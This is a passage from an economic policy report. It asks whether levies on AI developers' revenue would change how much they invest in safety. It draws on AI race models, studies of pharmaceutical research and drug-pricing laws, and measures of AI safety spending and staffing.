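Finally, developers in these two models have no research budget. Safety slows them down but costs no money, so a levy cannot force them to cut it. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues do include limited resources. In their model, extra resources add to the danger when the number of firms exceeds a critical threshold. Above that same threshold, AGI has a negative expected value for the firms racing to build it, although they race anyway. In a less crowded race, a levy could make developers more careful by shrinking the prize and less careful by reducing their budgets.

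There is little evidence on whether people behave as the models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), human players repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. They often chose the unsafe option, even in the version of the game that was riskiest for them. Players who were behind chose it more than players who were ahead, and pairs who had both been unsafe tended to stay that way. This supports the idea that rivalry makes people reckless, and suggests that a moderate change in payoffs may not be enough to make competitors more careful once a race is under way. But the experiment varied the risk and not the prize, so it doesn't directly test the effect of a levy.

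### Newer race models

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) treats a windfall clause as a way for the winner to share the prize with its rival. In the model, two players race to deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays an investment cost I. With probability p, the system is safe and yields a prize worth V, of which the second player gets a share S. Otherwise, each player loses D.

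A player deploys as soon as leading is better than following. Both face the same expected loss from a disaster, so that loss cancels out of the comparison, and the players deploy once V reaches

I/[(1 − 2S)p].

The severity of the disaster, D, does not appear in the formula. Increasing it does not delay deployment, because a player that waits expects its rival to deploy and expose it to the same danger.

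Suppose the investment costs 10, the system is safe with probability 0.8, and a disaster would cause each player a loss of 100. If the winner takes everything, the players deploy once the prize is worth 12.5. If both players' potential losses are counted, deployment is worthwhile only when the prize reaches 62.5. Sharing 40% of the prize with the loser raises the players' threshold to 62.5, and an equal split removes all pressure to deploy first. Tan suggests sharing more than the calculation requires, because nobody knows the true probability of a disaster or how much damage it would do.

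O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a different policy, in which the money goes to the public instead of the losing developer. If the winner in the example paid 40% to a government and the loser got no benefit from it, the threshold would rise only from 12.5 to 20.8. Paying the loser works much better because it makes losing better as well as making winning worse. But it would be hard to defend politically and might attract new companies hoping to collect the loser's share. According to the essay on chief executives, paying investors in every AGI company would probably break antitrust law.

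*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that, unlike Tan's players, can reduce the danger by waiting. Both firms earn profits throughout, and each decides when to stop advancing its technology for good. Once both have stopped, the risk of disaster ends and they keep earning from what they have built. A firm's decision depends on whether further progress raises its profit, in percentage terms, faster than it adds to the risk of disaster.

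A levy can make a firm more careful if it reduces the percentage gain from further progress. Suppose another month of progress would raise a firm's annual profit from $100 billion to $110 billion, a 10% gain, but carries a 7% risk of disaster. Without a levy, the firm carries on. A flat 20% levy doesn't change that, because profit after the levy still rises by 10%, from $80 billion to $88 billion. But if the levy takes half of all profit above $100 billion, profit after the levy rises by only 5%, from $100 billion to $105 billion. That gain is not worth a 7% risk, so the firm would stop if it expected its rival to stop too.

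A levy whose rate rises with profit could restrain firms that a flat levy would not affect. The 2020 windfall clause has rising brackets, while the 3% revenue taxes are flat. The model leaves out the cost of development, so it cannot show whether a flat levy would make the research itself unaffordable. A rising rate also would not solve the problem of secrecy. Fudenberg and Koh find that when firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, both may keep racing until a disaster occurs.

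The levy might also have to be very large. In Gan's race model, the prize developers compete for is half of the industry's total value at the end of the race. Reducing that share to a quarter lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. To achieve this, a levy would have to take two thirds of the contested prize and none of the rest, which is more than the 2020 clause's top rate of 50%. The contest also matters less if AI is less dangerous than Gan's main scenario assumes. Ending the contest closes 91% of the gap between racing and a coordinated pace when an unrestrained race has a 75% chance of catastrophe, but only 69% when that chance is 25%.

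These models differ on what would happen if the proceeds paid for safety research. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can pause and resume, and faster progress in safety makes it easier for them to keep to a safe pace together. In Gan's model, more productive safety research leads developers to race faster, but this cancels only 26% to 34% of the reduction in risk.

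### Is dearer computing power a better brake?

A government could raise the cost of competing, for instance by taxing data centres or their electricity, rather than reduce the prize. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, studied a race in which developers buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance. Better performance improves a developer's chance of winning but may also make the system harder to keep safe.

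When the developers are identical, a higher price for computing power makes the outcome safer if and only if

θ > α/β.

Here α is the percentage increase in safety from 1% more computing power for safety research, β is the percentage increase in performance from 1% more computing power for performance, and θ is the percentage by which safety falls when performance rises by 1%. A higher price makes developers do less of both kinds of research. That helps if the lost performance would have created more danger than the lost safety research would have removed.

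Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so a higher price for computing power improves safety only if θ is more than 1. Each developer starts with an 80% chance that its own system causes no disaster. The price then rises enough to cut the computing power developers use for each purpose to a quarter. If θ is 1.5, that chance rises to about 85%. If θ is 0.5, it falls to about 74%. The value of θ for frontier AI is uncertain and may vary by product. Jensen and colleagues suggest it could be low for self-driving cars, because customers will not buy a car that drives well but crashes.

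In this model, a developer's payoff is the expected prize, minus the expected cost of a disaster, minus its spending on computing power. A 20% revenue levy reduces only the prize, so the developer behaves exactly as if the prize were unchanged and computing power and disasters had both become 25% more expensive (1/0.8 = 1.25). The higher relative cost of a disaster should encourage safety, whatever the value of θ, so the levy should do somewhat more for safety than an equivalent rise in the price of computing power. On this reasoning, a profit tax that fully refunded losses would do better still, because it would make disasters relatively more costly without making computing power more expensive.

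Unlike a revenue levy, a higher price for computing power would raise the cost of internal research, as Wyden's data centre tax would. Gan's study of how developers divide their computing power cites Anthropic's description of its supply as "a single, fungible pool" for research, customers and internal use. It also reports that, at one leading developer in 2026, at least 73% of spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers. If developers expected a revenue levy to be temporary, they might shift computing power from customers to research until it ended, and much of that research would be on capabilities. A permanent levy would give them less reason to do this, because it would also apply to revenue from future models.

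Jensen and colleagues warn that when safety becomes much harder as performance improves, subsidising the weaker of two developers tends to make the outcome more dangerous, because it narrows the gap between them and both cut corners on safety. A tax that exempts the weaker developer would probably have a similar effect. An enormous subsidy for a single developer can make the outcome very safe, since that developer need not worry about being overtaken, but few governments would want to create such a monopoly.

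The model keeps the same set of competitors throughout, so it cannot show what happens if higher costs drive a developer out of the race. In a plain-language summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen concludes that changing the price alone is not an especially promising way to improve safety. A tax or subsidy that depends on what a developer does, such as a discount for passing a safety audit, would probably work much better.

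## What happens to drug research when expected revenue falls?

Economists have spent more than twenty years measuring how drug companies' research responds to the revenue they expect. They broadly agree that lower expected revenue leads to less research, but *Understanding biopharmaceutical investment decision-making* reports published elasticities from 0.23 to 6. A 10% fall in revenue means about 2% fewer new drugs at the bottom of that range and 60% fewer at the top.

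The effect of revenue on research is hard to measure partly because research also affects revenue. A successful new drug enlarges its own market, and when the science in a field is going well, companies both discover more drugs and sell more of them. Simply comparing high-revenue fields with low-revenue ones would therefore attribute some of the effect of good science to revenue. The better studies look for changes in revenue that affected some kinds of drugs but not others, for reasons unrelated to the science.

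### Three studies of market size

Acemoglu and Linn (2004) used changes in the American population to study how market size affects the number of new drugs. Different age groups take different drugs, so when one age group grows or becomes richer, the market for its drugs grows too. They calculated the potential market for 33 categories of drug from 1970 to 2000 and counted the new drugs in each. When the potential market grew by 1%, the number of new molecular entities (drugs with an active ingredient that nobody had sold before) rose by 4% to 6%.

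Those figures look implausibly large, since they imply that a 10% smaller market would eliminate about half of all such drugs. But a 1% rise in the potential market went with a 4% rise in actual sales, so the elasticity with respect to actual sales is only 1 to 1.5. Oddly, the number of new drugs tracked the current size of the market more closely than its size five years later, even though a company that starts research today will not sell the resulting drug for many years.

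Dubois and colleagues (2015) also relied on population changes, but they used worldwide sales and estimated each drug's expected lifetime revenue. Their preferred elasticity is 0.23, and they calculated that one more drug reaches the market for about every $2.5 billion of additional revenue. At that elasticity, 1% more drugs require about 4.3% more revenue, so an additional drug requires more than four times the revenue of an average one.

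The third study used a change in the law. Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people, did not cover most drugs bought at pharmacies until 2006. The new coverage, called Part D, raised sales of Alzheimer's drugs much more than sales of contraceptives. Blume-Kohout and Sood (2013) compared 49 classes of drug according to how much of their market Medicare supplied. They counted the drugs entering phase I trials, the first tests in people, and found an elasticity of 2.4 to 4.7. The elasticity for drug launches worldwide was 2.8.

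Congress passed the law in 2003, and in 2004 and 2005 the number of drugs entering phase I was already 26% above the earlier trend. Companies had not yet made any extra sales under the new scheme, so they must have been responding to expected revenue rather than cash they had already received. By 2008 to 2010 the increase had reached 51%.

Dranove, Garthwaite and Hermosilla (2020) followed the effects of Part D for longer and found that the increase in trials began with the least novel drugs. Trials of the most novel drugs took many years to increase.

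### Why the estimates differ so much

Filson, Van Nuys and colleagues (2025), in *The Elasticity of Pharmaceutical Innovation*, reviewed this evidence for the Schaeffer Center at the University of Southern California, which funded the work. They concluded that the long-run elasticity of innovation with respect to American revenue typically lies between 0.25 and 1.5.

Their review also covers simulations, which assume a way that companies make decisions and calculate what they would do under different prices. Abbott and Vernon (2007) simulated a company deciding which drugs to put into phase I. Filson (2012) simulated competition between companies within one class of drug. The table's last column gives the elasticities after Filson and colleagues converted them to actual American revenue.

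| Study | What changed revenue | What the study counted | Published estimate | Converted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Linn | Age and income of the US population | New molecular entities | 4 to 6 | 1 to 1.5 |
| Dubois and colleagues | Population changes, with worldwide sales | New drugs | 0.23 | 0.23 to 0.58 |
| Blume-Kohout and Sood | Medicare drug coverage | Drug launches | 2.8 | 2.8, short run only |
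| Abbott and Vernon | Simulated price cuts of 10% to 25% | Phase I trials | About 0.4, for price | About 0.6 |
| Abbott and Vernon | Simulated price cuts of 40% to 50% | Phase I trials | About 1, for price | About 1.4 |
| Filson | Simulated change in number of patients | New drugs | About 1 | About 1 |

Some of the disagreement disappears once the studies measure the same thing. Dubois and colleagues included sales outside the United States, where profit margins are much lower and a lost dollar of revenue probably matters less. About 40% of the revenue was American. If foreign revenue had no effect on research, the American elasticity would be 0.23 divided by 0.4, or about 0.58. Price estimates need a different correction, because when a drug's price falls by 10%, patients buy about 3% more, so revenue falls by only about 7%.

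Other differences are real, because the effect depends on how long companies have had to adjust. In one of Filson's simulations, every country abandons its price controls, and the number of research programmes almost triples at first. Companies then realise that the programmes will produce competing drugs, and the number settles at about 50% above its original level. The short-run increase is four times the long-run one. This difference between short-run and long-run responses is the main reason the review sets aside the high Medicare estimate.

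Large price cuts also have a disproportionate effect. A company that has chosen the most profitable price loses little if a government makes it charge slightly less. If the government pushes the price down to the cost of manufacturing, the company makes no profit and has no reason to do the research.

The effect of a price cut also varies between fields of medicine. If only a few companies have the know-how to work in a field, they may earn economic rent there, and a modest price cut can leave research unchanged (an elasticity of zero). In a field with few patients, the same cut could end research.

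The range of 0.25 to 1.5 is a judgement, not a statistical margin of error. The lower end is based largely on Dubois and colleagues, who had to estimate 9 to 19 of the 20 years of sales for each drug. Errors in those estimates could have made the effect look too small. The upper end depends on the claim that short-run responses are larger than long-run ones, and the evidence for that is a model by the review's own lead author. The claim is reasonable, but if the response to Medicare coverage turned out to last, 1.5 would be too low.

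A single elasticity can also be meaningless. In 1991 American health authorities recommended the hepatitis B vaccine for all infants, and over the following decade the vaccination rate rose from almost zero to 90%. The number of new trials more than doubled, from 1.25 to 3.25 a year. But treating the initial vaccination rate as zero makes its percentage increase infinite, so the standard formula gives an elasticity of zero.

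### How the Congressional Budget Office models research

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the costs of legislation for Congress, needs to predict the effects of laws that have no precedent. It used to apply an elasticity from earlier studies to the whole industry. Since 2021 it has simulated companies' decisions about individual drugs, using the model described in *CBO's Simulation Model of New Drug Development* (Adams, 2021).

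After laboratory and animal studies, a new drug goes through three phases of trials in people. The early trials mainly test whether the drug is safe, and the later, larger ones test whether it works. In the survey that CBO used, companies spent an average of $25 million on phase I, $59 million on phase II and $255 million on phase III. Before each phase, a company in the model compares its expected gains with its expected spending.

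The calculation starts from the last phase and works backwards. Let R be the value of a drug's lifetime sales, C the cost of a phase and p the chance of completing it successfully. A company enters phase III if

p₃R > C₃.

Phase II is worth entering only for the chance to go on to phase III, and the company can always stop if the drug looks unprofitable by then. It therefore enters phase II if

p₂ × (average value of p₃R − C₃, counting losses as zero) > C₂.

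The rule for phase I has the same form, one step further back.

For example, a company might have a drug that could be worth either $1 billion or $200 million, with equal odds, and expect to find out which during phase II. Phase III costs $250 million and succeeds 60% of the time. For the billion-dollar drug, phase III has a net value of 0.6 × 1,000 − 250, or $350 million. For the weaker drug, the expected return of $120 million is less than the cost of phase III, so the company would stop. The average value of reaching phase III is $175 million. If phase II costs $60 million and succeeds 40% of the time, its expected return is 0.4 × 175, or $70 million, which exceeds its cost, so the company goes ahead.

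Now suppose a new law cuts the value of billion-dollar drugs by 20%. A company that has already finished phase II with such a drug still runs phase III, because 0.6 × 800 is $480 million, far more than the trial costs. But the net value of phase III has fallen by a third, from $350 million to $230 million, since the trial costs as much as before. The expected return on phase II is now 0.4 × 115, or $46 million, which is less than phase II costs, so a company that hasn't started it will abandon the drug.

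The full model shows the same pattern. Adams considers a policy that reduces expected returns by 15% to 25% for drugs in the top fifth and does not change them for the rest. The number of drugs entering phase III immediately falls by 0.6%, the number entering phase II by 3%, and the number entering phase I by 4%.

Patients would notice little at first, because a drug takes about seven years to get from phase I to approval. The policy reduces the number of drugs reaching the market each year by an average of 0.5% in the first decade, 5% in the second and 8% in the third. By the third decade, the drugs have passed through all three decisions under the policy. Compounding the three immediate effects gives a loss of about 7.4%, which is most of the 8%.

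The fall of roughly 20% applies only to the drugs with the highest expected returns, not to the whole industry's revenue, so dividing 8% by 20% does not give an elasticity of 0.4. Companies are least likely to abandon these drugs, and a policy that took the same amount evenly from all drugs would probably stop more of them. The ratio also depends on the date, since the same policy has sixteen times as much effect in the third decade as in the first.

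Filson and colleagues use the model to derive an elasticity of about 0.45 in the third decade, based on their calculation that the policy reduces total expected profits by 18%. They regard this elasticity as a minimum. It is a fair summary of one policy after 20 years or more, but using it to predict the next five years would greatly overstate the loss.

The model's estimates are also imprecise. The loss in the third decade ranges from 21 to 59 drugs in the middle two thirds of its simulations, and Adams expects the true range to be wider because the model may be wrong.

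### The Medicare price law of 2022

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 allowed Medicare to negotiate the prices of some of its most expensive drugs. Medicare selected 10 drugs for the first round, with new prices from 2026. It adds 15 more for 2027, another 15 for 2028 and 20 for each later year. The law also makes companies pay Medicare a rebate when they raise prices faster than inflation.

CBO (2023) estimated that the law would mean 13 fewer new drugs over 30 years, out of about 1,300. Vogel and colleagues (2024) report that CBO expected only one of those 13 losses to come in the first decade.

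The estimate is low mainly because CBO expected the law to reduce worldwide revenue from new drugs by only 1% to 3%. The reduction is small because companies can set higher launch prices, and the negotiated price applies only to Medicare and only after about a decade on the market. Revenue lost that late also matters less, because at the 8.6% discount rate in CBO's newer model, a dollar of sales ten years after launch is worth about 44 cents at launch.

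Other forecasts are far higher. *Models attempting to quantify the relationship between drug development and financial return* cites a forecast of 139 fewer drugs over ten years. In 2021, before the bill took its final form, the economists Philipson and Durie predicted 135 fewer by 2039.

Uncertainty about the elasticity cannot explain the whole gap between forecasts. If revenue falls by 1% to 3% and the elasticity is between 0.25 and 1.5, the law will prevent between 3 and 59 of the 1,300 drugs CBO expects. A loss of 139 drugs in ten years would be almost a third of the roughly 440 that CBO expects in a decade. Even with an elasticity of 1.5, revenue would have to fall by about 21% to cause that loss. The highest forecasts must be based on a much bigger loss of revenue than CBO's, a much stronger response to it, or both.

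### Is CBO's estimate too low or too high?

Filson and colleagues think the model understates the loss. The 2021 version assumed that a price law has no effect on laboratory research before phase I, the stage with the largest effect in Filson's own model. It also assumed that a policy aimed at best-selling drugs affects only companies that already expect to have one. But a company that sees a one-in-ten chance of a best-seller also loses expected revenue, as it would under a windfall tax.

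*Is the Revised Congressional Budget Office Model of New Drug Development*, by the British health economics consultancy OHE, raises more objections. PhRMA, the American drug industry's lobby group, appears to have commissioned OHE's earlier critique, OHE (2022). The new paper's best objection is that the model counts only new drugs. Companies also test drugs they already sell against other diseases, and about 65% of cancer drugs have more than one approved use. OHE adds that CBO assumes a steady 44 new drugs a year although approvals have been rising, so the same percentage loss could mean more lost drugs than CBO estimates.

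OHE also objects that a drug in the model goes ahead if it earns any profit at all, even 0.1%, when investors could get 7% on the stock market. This objection is weaker because CBO's calculation already includes the cost of capital. A drug that only just breaks even in the newer model has earned its investors 8.6% a year, though companies may well demand more than that for a risky project.

CBO has accepted some of the criticism. *CBO's Model of Drug Development* (Adams 2025) describes a new version of the model that distinguishes between types of drug and lets a company's early estimate of a drug's value inform its later ones. The new version also uses total American sales instead of Medicare sales alone. It still takes laboratory research as given and leaves out new uses for existing drugs and the effects on patients' health.

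On the other side, *Medicare Drug Price Negotiation Is Having a Minimal Impact on Pharma R&D*, from the think tank FREOPP, argues that the law will do very little harm. It studied the first ten negotiated prices, assuming that each company would cut research spending in proportion to its lost revenue. It also assumed that new drugs would fall in proportion to research spending, based on the company's record from 2014 to 2023. The estimated loss totaled 0.62 of a drug, less than 0.5% of the companies' development of novel drugs.

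FREOPP calls this an upper bound because companies could protect research by cutting other costs. That may be right for these ten drugs, but it is a poor guide to the effect of the whole law. By 2030 Medicare will have selected 80 drugs. If each had the same effect as the first ten did on average, the loss would be about five drugs, not 0.62. The method also assumes that companies fund research from current sales, but the response to Part D suggests that they look ahead. A company deciding today whether to start a project cares about the price Medicare will pay in the 2040s, which the first ten prices barely affect.

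CBO's *How Changes to Funding for the NIH* (2025) examines a permanent 10% cut in what the National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of medical research, gives outside scientists for work before human trials. CBO estimates that the cut would lead to 1 fewer new drug in the first decade, 9 fewer in the second and 20 fewer in the third. That total is more than twice the loss from the Medicare law. The cut would save about $3 billion a year at 2020 spending levels, while CBO originally expected price negotiation to save the government $25 billion in 2031 alone. On these figures, a dollar of public money for early research produces far more new drugs than a dollar of sales revenue late in a drug's life, although CBO did not consider how companies might respond to the cut.

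### What has happened since 2022

New drug approvals can't yet show the law's effect on research. CBO estimates that the law will prevent one of about 440 new drugs in its first decade, a difference too small to detect. Researchers have therefore looked at trials and investment, which respond sooner.

*The Inflation Reduction Act and Drug Development* (Zheng, Patterson and Campbell, 2025) is a study from the National Pharmaceutical Council (NPC), a research group that drug companies fund. It counts industry-funded trials of drugs already on the market, excluding vaccines and Covid-19 treatments. Companies started an average of 136 such trials a month between July 2014 and the law's passage in August 2022, and 84 a month over the next two years, a fall of 38.4%. The number had been falling gradually before the law passed. Zheng and colleagues projected that earlier trend forward and expected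 99 new trials in August 2024, but companies started 71.

The study compared industry trials with government-funded ones, which a price law should not affect. It found no statistically significant change in government-funded trials after the law passed, but their number fell by 32.4%, from about 18 a month to 12, nearly as steep a fall as in industry trials. With so few trials, the test could easily miss a real decline.

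If industry-funded trials had fallen by the same 32.4%, companies would have started about 92 a month. They started 84, only 9% fewer. The law looks worse over a shorter period. Between the year before it passed and the most recent year, industry-funded trials fell by 30.8% and government-funded trials by 16.9%, which leaves industry about 17% below where it would have been had it matched the government-funded decline. Something seems to have affected companies in particular, but most of the 38.4% decline probably has other causes.

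Rising interest rates could also have contributed to the fall in trials, since the Federal Reserve raised rates 11 times between March 2022 and July 2023. Zheng and colleagues reply that expensive borrowing should hurt small companies most, yet the 20 largest companies cut their trials more than the others did. That is reasonable, but large companies could have had their own reasons to cut back.

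The size of the fall is also hard to explain, because even with an elasticity of 6, a 3% fall in revenue would reduce research by only 18%. Trials of existing drugs may be unusually sensitive to expected revenue, however, because their revenue comes late. If a company starts testing a pill against a second disease five years after its first approval and gets approval for that use three years later, it may have only one year of sales for the new use before a negotiated price applies. CBO's model leaves out this kind of research, so a large effect on these trials would not contradict its forecast for new drugs.

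### Pills and biologic drugs

The law treats two kinds of medicine differently, which allows a better test of its effect on research. Medicare can select a small-molecule drug, usually a pill, for price negotiation 7 years after approval, but must wait 11 years for a biologic, a drug made from living cells. In both cases, the new price takes effect about two years after selection. Both kinds of drug faced the same interest rates and pandemic aftermath, so if the law reduced research, trials of small-molecule drugs should have fallen more than trials of biologics.

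After the Inflation Reduction Act, trials of approved small-molecule drugs fell more than trials of approved biologics. In the National Pharmaceutical Council's data for all diseases, the declines were 47.3% and 32.9%. *Early impact of the Inflation Reduction Act* (Zheng, Patterson and Campbell, 2025) looked only at cancer drugs, where research after approval is especially common, and found declines of 45.3% and 32.5%. The gap was much wider when it compared only the year before the law with the latest year, with small-molecule trials down 43.6% and biologic trials down 8.4%.

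Becaris Publishing reports that the NPC's newer study, *Do Early Signals Persist?* (2026), found falls of 40.7% for small-molecule cancer drugs and 36.3% for cancer biologics. The gap has shrunk from almost 13 percentage points to about 4. The NPC still estimates that companies start 3.4 fewer small-molecule trials a month relative to biologics, down from 4.5 in the earlier study.

This is the most persuasive evidence that the law has changed research, but it is a better guide to where research moved than to how much was lost. When a company moves money from a pill to a biologic, one count falls and the other rises, so part of the gap could reflect a shift between the two kinds of drug without any fall in research overall. Companies may also have been moving towards biologics for scientific reasons.

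### Investment and the law's actual savings

Financial measures are more encouraging than counts of trials. *Sustaining pharmaceutical innovation after the Inflation Reduction Act* reports that research spending, investment in biotechnology, mergers and licensing deals were all higher in the six quarters after the law passed than in the six before. In its 2023 letter, CBO found that the share of venture capital going to drug companies had not fallen and, if anything, was rising. Neither result rules out an effect, since spending might have grown faster without the law, and a rising share of venture capital can still mean less money if the total is shrinking.

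Small companies may have done worse. *The Inflation Reduction Act's Impact Upon Early-Stage Venture Capital Investments* (Schulthess, O'Loughlin and colleagues, 2025) found that companies worth up to $2 billion started 35% fewer trials. But its count starts in September 2021, when a member of Congress introduced the bill, almost a year before it became law. Investors may have reacted early, as companies did before Part D. The early start also makes it harder to separate the law's effect from everything else that affected small biotechnology firms in 2021 and 2022.

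CBO now expects the law's three main Medicare drug provisions to increase the federal deficit, after forecasting in September 2022 that they would reduce it by a combined $129 billion by 2031. In July 2026, CBO reported that price negotiation and inflation rebates had saved less than forecast, and that the third provision, which limits what patients pay for drugs, had cost much more because patients were using more drugs.

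If Medicare is paying more than CBO expected, companies have presumably lost less revenue, and the estimate of 13 fewer drugs may be too high. Greater use of drugs could offset part of the loss, although the law also makes manufacturers pay more of the cost of Medicare's coverage. Some of the shortfall in savings comes from later legislation. CRFB's *Part D Costs on the Rise Due to IRA's Benefit Redesign* notes that the One Big Beautiful Bill Act restricted which drugs Medicare can negotiate over.

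The savings may still grow. FREOPP estimates that the first ten negotiated prices averaged about 22% below what Medicare's insurers were already paying after discounts. The second round, announced in November 2025, made much larger cuts. BioWorld reports that those prices would have reduced net spending on the selected drugs by 44% if they had applied in 2024, or by 36% after adjusting for other changes in the law.

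### The "most favoured nation" deals

Drug companies could lose much more revenue from the Trump administration's attempt to tie American drug prices to foreign ones, which it calls "most favoured nation" pricing. According to CSIS's *Securing the Future of the U.S. Biopharmaceutical Industry*, the administration wrote to 17 large drug companies in July 2025. It demanded the lowest international prices for Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, and a guarantee of similar treatment for new drugs. By May 2026 all 17 had signed voluntary agreements, and the Council of Economic Advisers' *Savings from Most-Favored-Nation (MFN) Drug Pricing Policy* (2026) says the administration is working with Congress to write them into law.

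Foreign prices for brand-name drugs are often less than half of American ones. CBO's *Alternative Approaches to Reducing Prescription Drug Prices* (2024) compared seven ways of lowering drug prices and found that only a cap based on foreign prices would reduce the average by more than 5%.

*Imposing MFN Pricing on Medicare and Medicaid Will Reduce Global Pharmaceutical R&D* (Ostertag, 2026) reports an estimate by Philipson and colleagues that applying most-favored-nation (MFN) pricing to all of Medicare and Medicaid would reduce worldwide drug revenue by 31% and research investment by 48%. This implies an elasticity of research investment with respect to revenue of about 1.55, just above the top of the range that Filson and colleagues consider typical. With an elasticity of 0.25, the same loss of revenue would reduce research investment by less than 8%.

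The actual deals are much narrower. Chandra (2026), in *Taking Stock of Most-Favored Nation Deals*, notes that they mainly cover Medicaid and TrumpRx, the administration's scheme for selling drugs directly to patients. Companies also promised to invest in American factories in return for some protection from tariffs. The guarantee for new drugs could matter most, because it would reduce revenue from the day of launch, when each dollar counts most towards the decision to invest. Companies could recover some of the loss by raising prices abroad or by launching drugs later in countries that insist on low prices.

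Economists do not yet know how the deals are affecting research, and *Ten high-priority areas for health policy research in 2026-2027* lists the question among those that most need an answer. Past experience may not be a good guide if Congress adopts the full policy. A 31% fall in revenue would probably be far larger than the changes on which most of the market-size estimates are based. In Abbott and Vernon's simulation, large price cuts reduced research more than twice as much per dollar of lost revenue as small ones.

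## How is research output measured?

The drug studies disagree partly because they count different things. After the Medicare price law of 2022, drug companies spent more on research but started fewer trials of existing drugs, so research seems to have grown or shrunk depending on the measure. Anyone studying how a levy affects AI safety research would have the same problem and much poorer data.

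### Five measures of drug research

| Measure | How soon it responds | What it leaves out | How a company could inflate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research spending | Within months | Whether the research finds anything | Book marketing studies as research |
| Patents | Within a few years | Discoveries that companies keep secret | File several patents on one drug |
| Trial starts | Within a year or two | Laboratory work, and whether the trial succeeds | Split one large trial into several small ones |
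| Approvals | After seven years or more | How much better the drug is than older ones | Develop close copies of existing drugs |
| Health gained | After a decade or more | Benefits that nobody recorded | Compare the drug with a weak alternative |

Research spending is an input. If chemists' wages rise by 10%, a company spends more without running any more experiments. Approvals and health gains are closer to what patients care about, but they respond so slowly that many other things will have changed by then.

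Estimates that use the same measure of research output can differ. Published estimates of the elasticity of trial starts after Medicare extended its drug coverage range from 2.4 to 4.7 because, as Filson and colleagues note, they cover different years. Estimates also depend on what counts as a new drug. In Acemoglu and Linn's study of market size, the elasticity was about 6 when the count included generics, which are copies of older drugs, and about 4 when it excluded them.

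### One loss of revenue, four answers

Suppose a drug company plans ten trials. Three would test near-copies of drugs already on sale, at $40 million each. Three would test improvements to existing drugs, at $100 million each, and four would test treatments for diseases that have none, at $120 million each.

Each near-copy has a 50% chance of approval, compared with 30% for each improvement and 15% for each new treatment. But allowing for the chance of failure, each near-copy adds only 1,000 years of healthy life, compared with 5,000 for each improvement and 20,500 for each new treatment.

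Expected revenue then falls by 10%, and the company drops the three near-copies because they were the least profitable.

| Measure | Before | After | Change | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research spending | $900 million | $780 million | −13% | 1.3 |
| Trial starts | 10 | 7 | −30% | 3 |
| Expected approvals | 3 | 1.5 | −50% | 5 |
| Expected years of healthy life | 100,000 | 97,000 | −3% | 0.3 |

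All four elasticities describe the same decision, so a critic of the price cut could truthfully say that it halved the number of new drugs, while a supporter could say, also truthfully, that patients lost almost nothing.

The pattern would reverse if the least profitable project were a useful one. A treatment for a rare disease, or for people who cannot pay much, may do a lot of good but earn little. If the company dropped one of the four new treatments and kept everything else, trial starts would fall by 10%, while the expected health gain would fall by 20.5%.

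Some researchers have tried to account for the value of what companies invent. Dranove, Garthwaite and Hermosilla found that Medicare's new coverage first increased trials of the least novel drugs, so a count that gave novel drugs more weight would have shown a smaller early response. Akcigit and colleagues, however, found that state taxes did not lower the average quality of inventions, which suggests that the lost inventions were about as good as the rest.

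Neither study measured patients' health. A drug that works in an entirely new way can be no better than the old one, and a more convenient form of a familiar drug may help many patients who would otherwise stop taking it.

### Eight measures of AI safety research

AI safety research has no equivalent of drug approval, in which a regulator confirms that a project has produced something that works. Researchers therefore have to choose among weaker measures of output.

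| Measure | How soon it responds | What it leaves out | How a developer could inflate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | Within months | Whether the work finds anything | Book product development as safety |
| Staff | Within a year | Research that AI systems do | Rename teams |
| Share of computing power | Within weeks | The total amount, and how well researchers use it | Count ordinary training runs as safety work |
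| Papers | In six months to two years | Unpublished work | Split one result into several papers |
| Citations | After two years or more | Recent or secret work | Cite its own papers |
| Evaluations published | At the next model release | Whether anyone acted on the results | Publish many easy tests |
| Methods used in released models | After one or two releases | How well the methods work | List every small feature separately |
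| Measured reduction in harm | After years, or never for rare disasters | Harm that nobody detects | Look for harm less carefully |

### Budgets and computing power

Most of the dollar figures that developers publish for safety are for grants to outsiders. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers, Google DeepMind's safety research fund gives out $5 million to $15 million a year. In February 2026 OpenAI committed $7.5 million to a fund for independent research on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The OpenAI Foundation has promised to invest at least $1 billion of its $25 billion within a year, but that sum covers health as well as AI.

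These grants are tiny next to what developers spend on computing. *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. One percent of that is about $90 million, twelve times OpenAI's grant. If Anthropic's safety research used 5% of the total, the share Gan assumes for a typical developer, it would have cost nearly $450 million in six months. A small error in the assumed share would therefore change the estimate of safety spending by more than the total of all the grants the companies disclose.

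A share can also mislead when the total changes. Suppose a developer uses 5% of its computing for safety research, and a levy leads it to cut its total computing by 20% and its safety computing by 10%. The safety share rises to about 5.6%, although the developer is doing less safety research.

### How many people work on safety?

The Future of Life Institute asked developers how many full-time technical staff worked mainly on safety research. It told them to count each person once and to separate immediate product safety, such as blocking attempts to bypass a model's restrictions, from longer-term research, such as working out what happens inside a model. Five companies returned the survey. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams but gave no numbers. Only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a figure, "10+", and it described the work of those staff as product safety.

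*Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's online summary of the March 2026 column by Olson, reports the columnist's outside estimate that about 373 of the more than 11,000 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%, hold safety roles. Mentat adds that the column does not disclose its counting method or define a safety role. The estimates range from roughly 200 people at OpenAI to two or three at xAI.

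Even if the count was right in March, the percentage may already be out of date. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, cites a headcount of about 5,300 at the end of September 2026 from the company's share prospectus, nearly half of Olson's total for all four companies. If a developer doubles its headcount and keeps the same safety team, the safety share halves without any loss of research.

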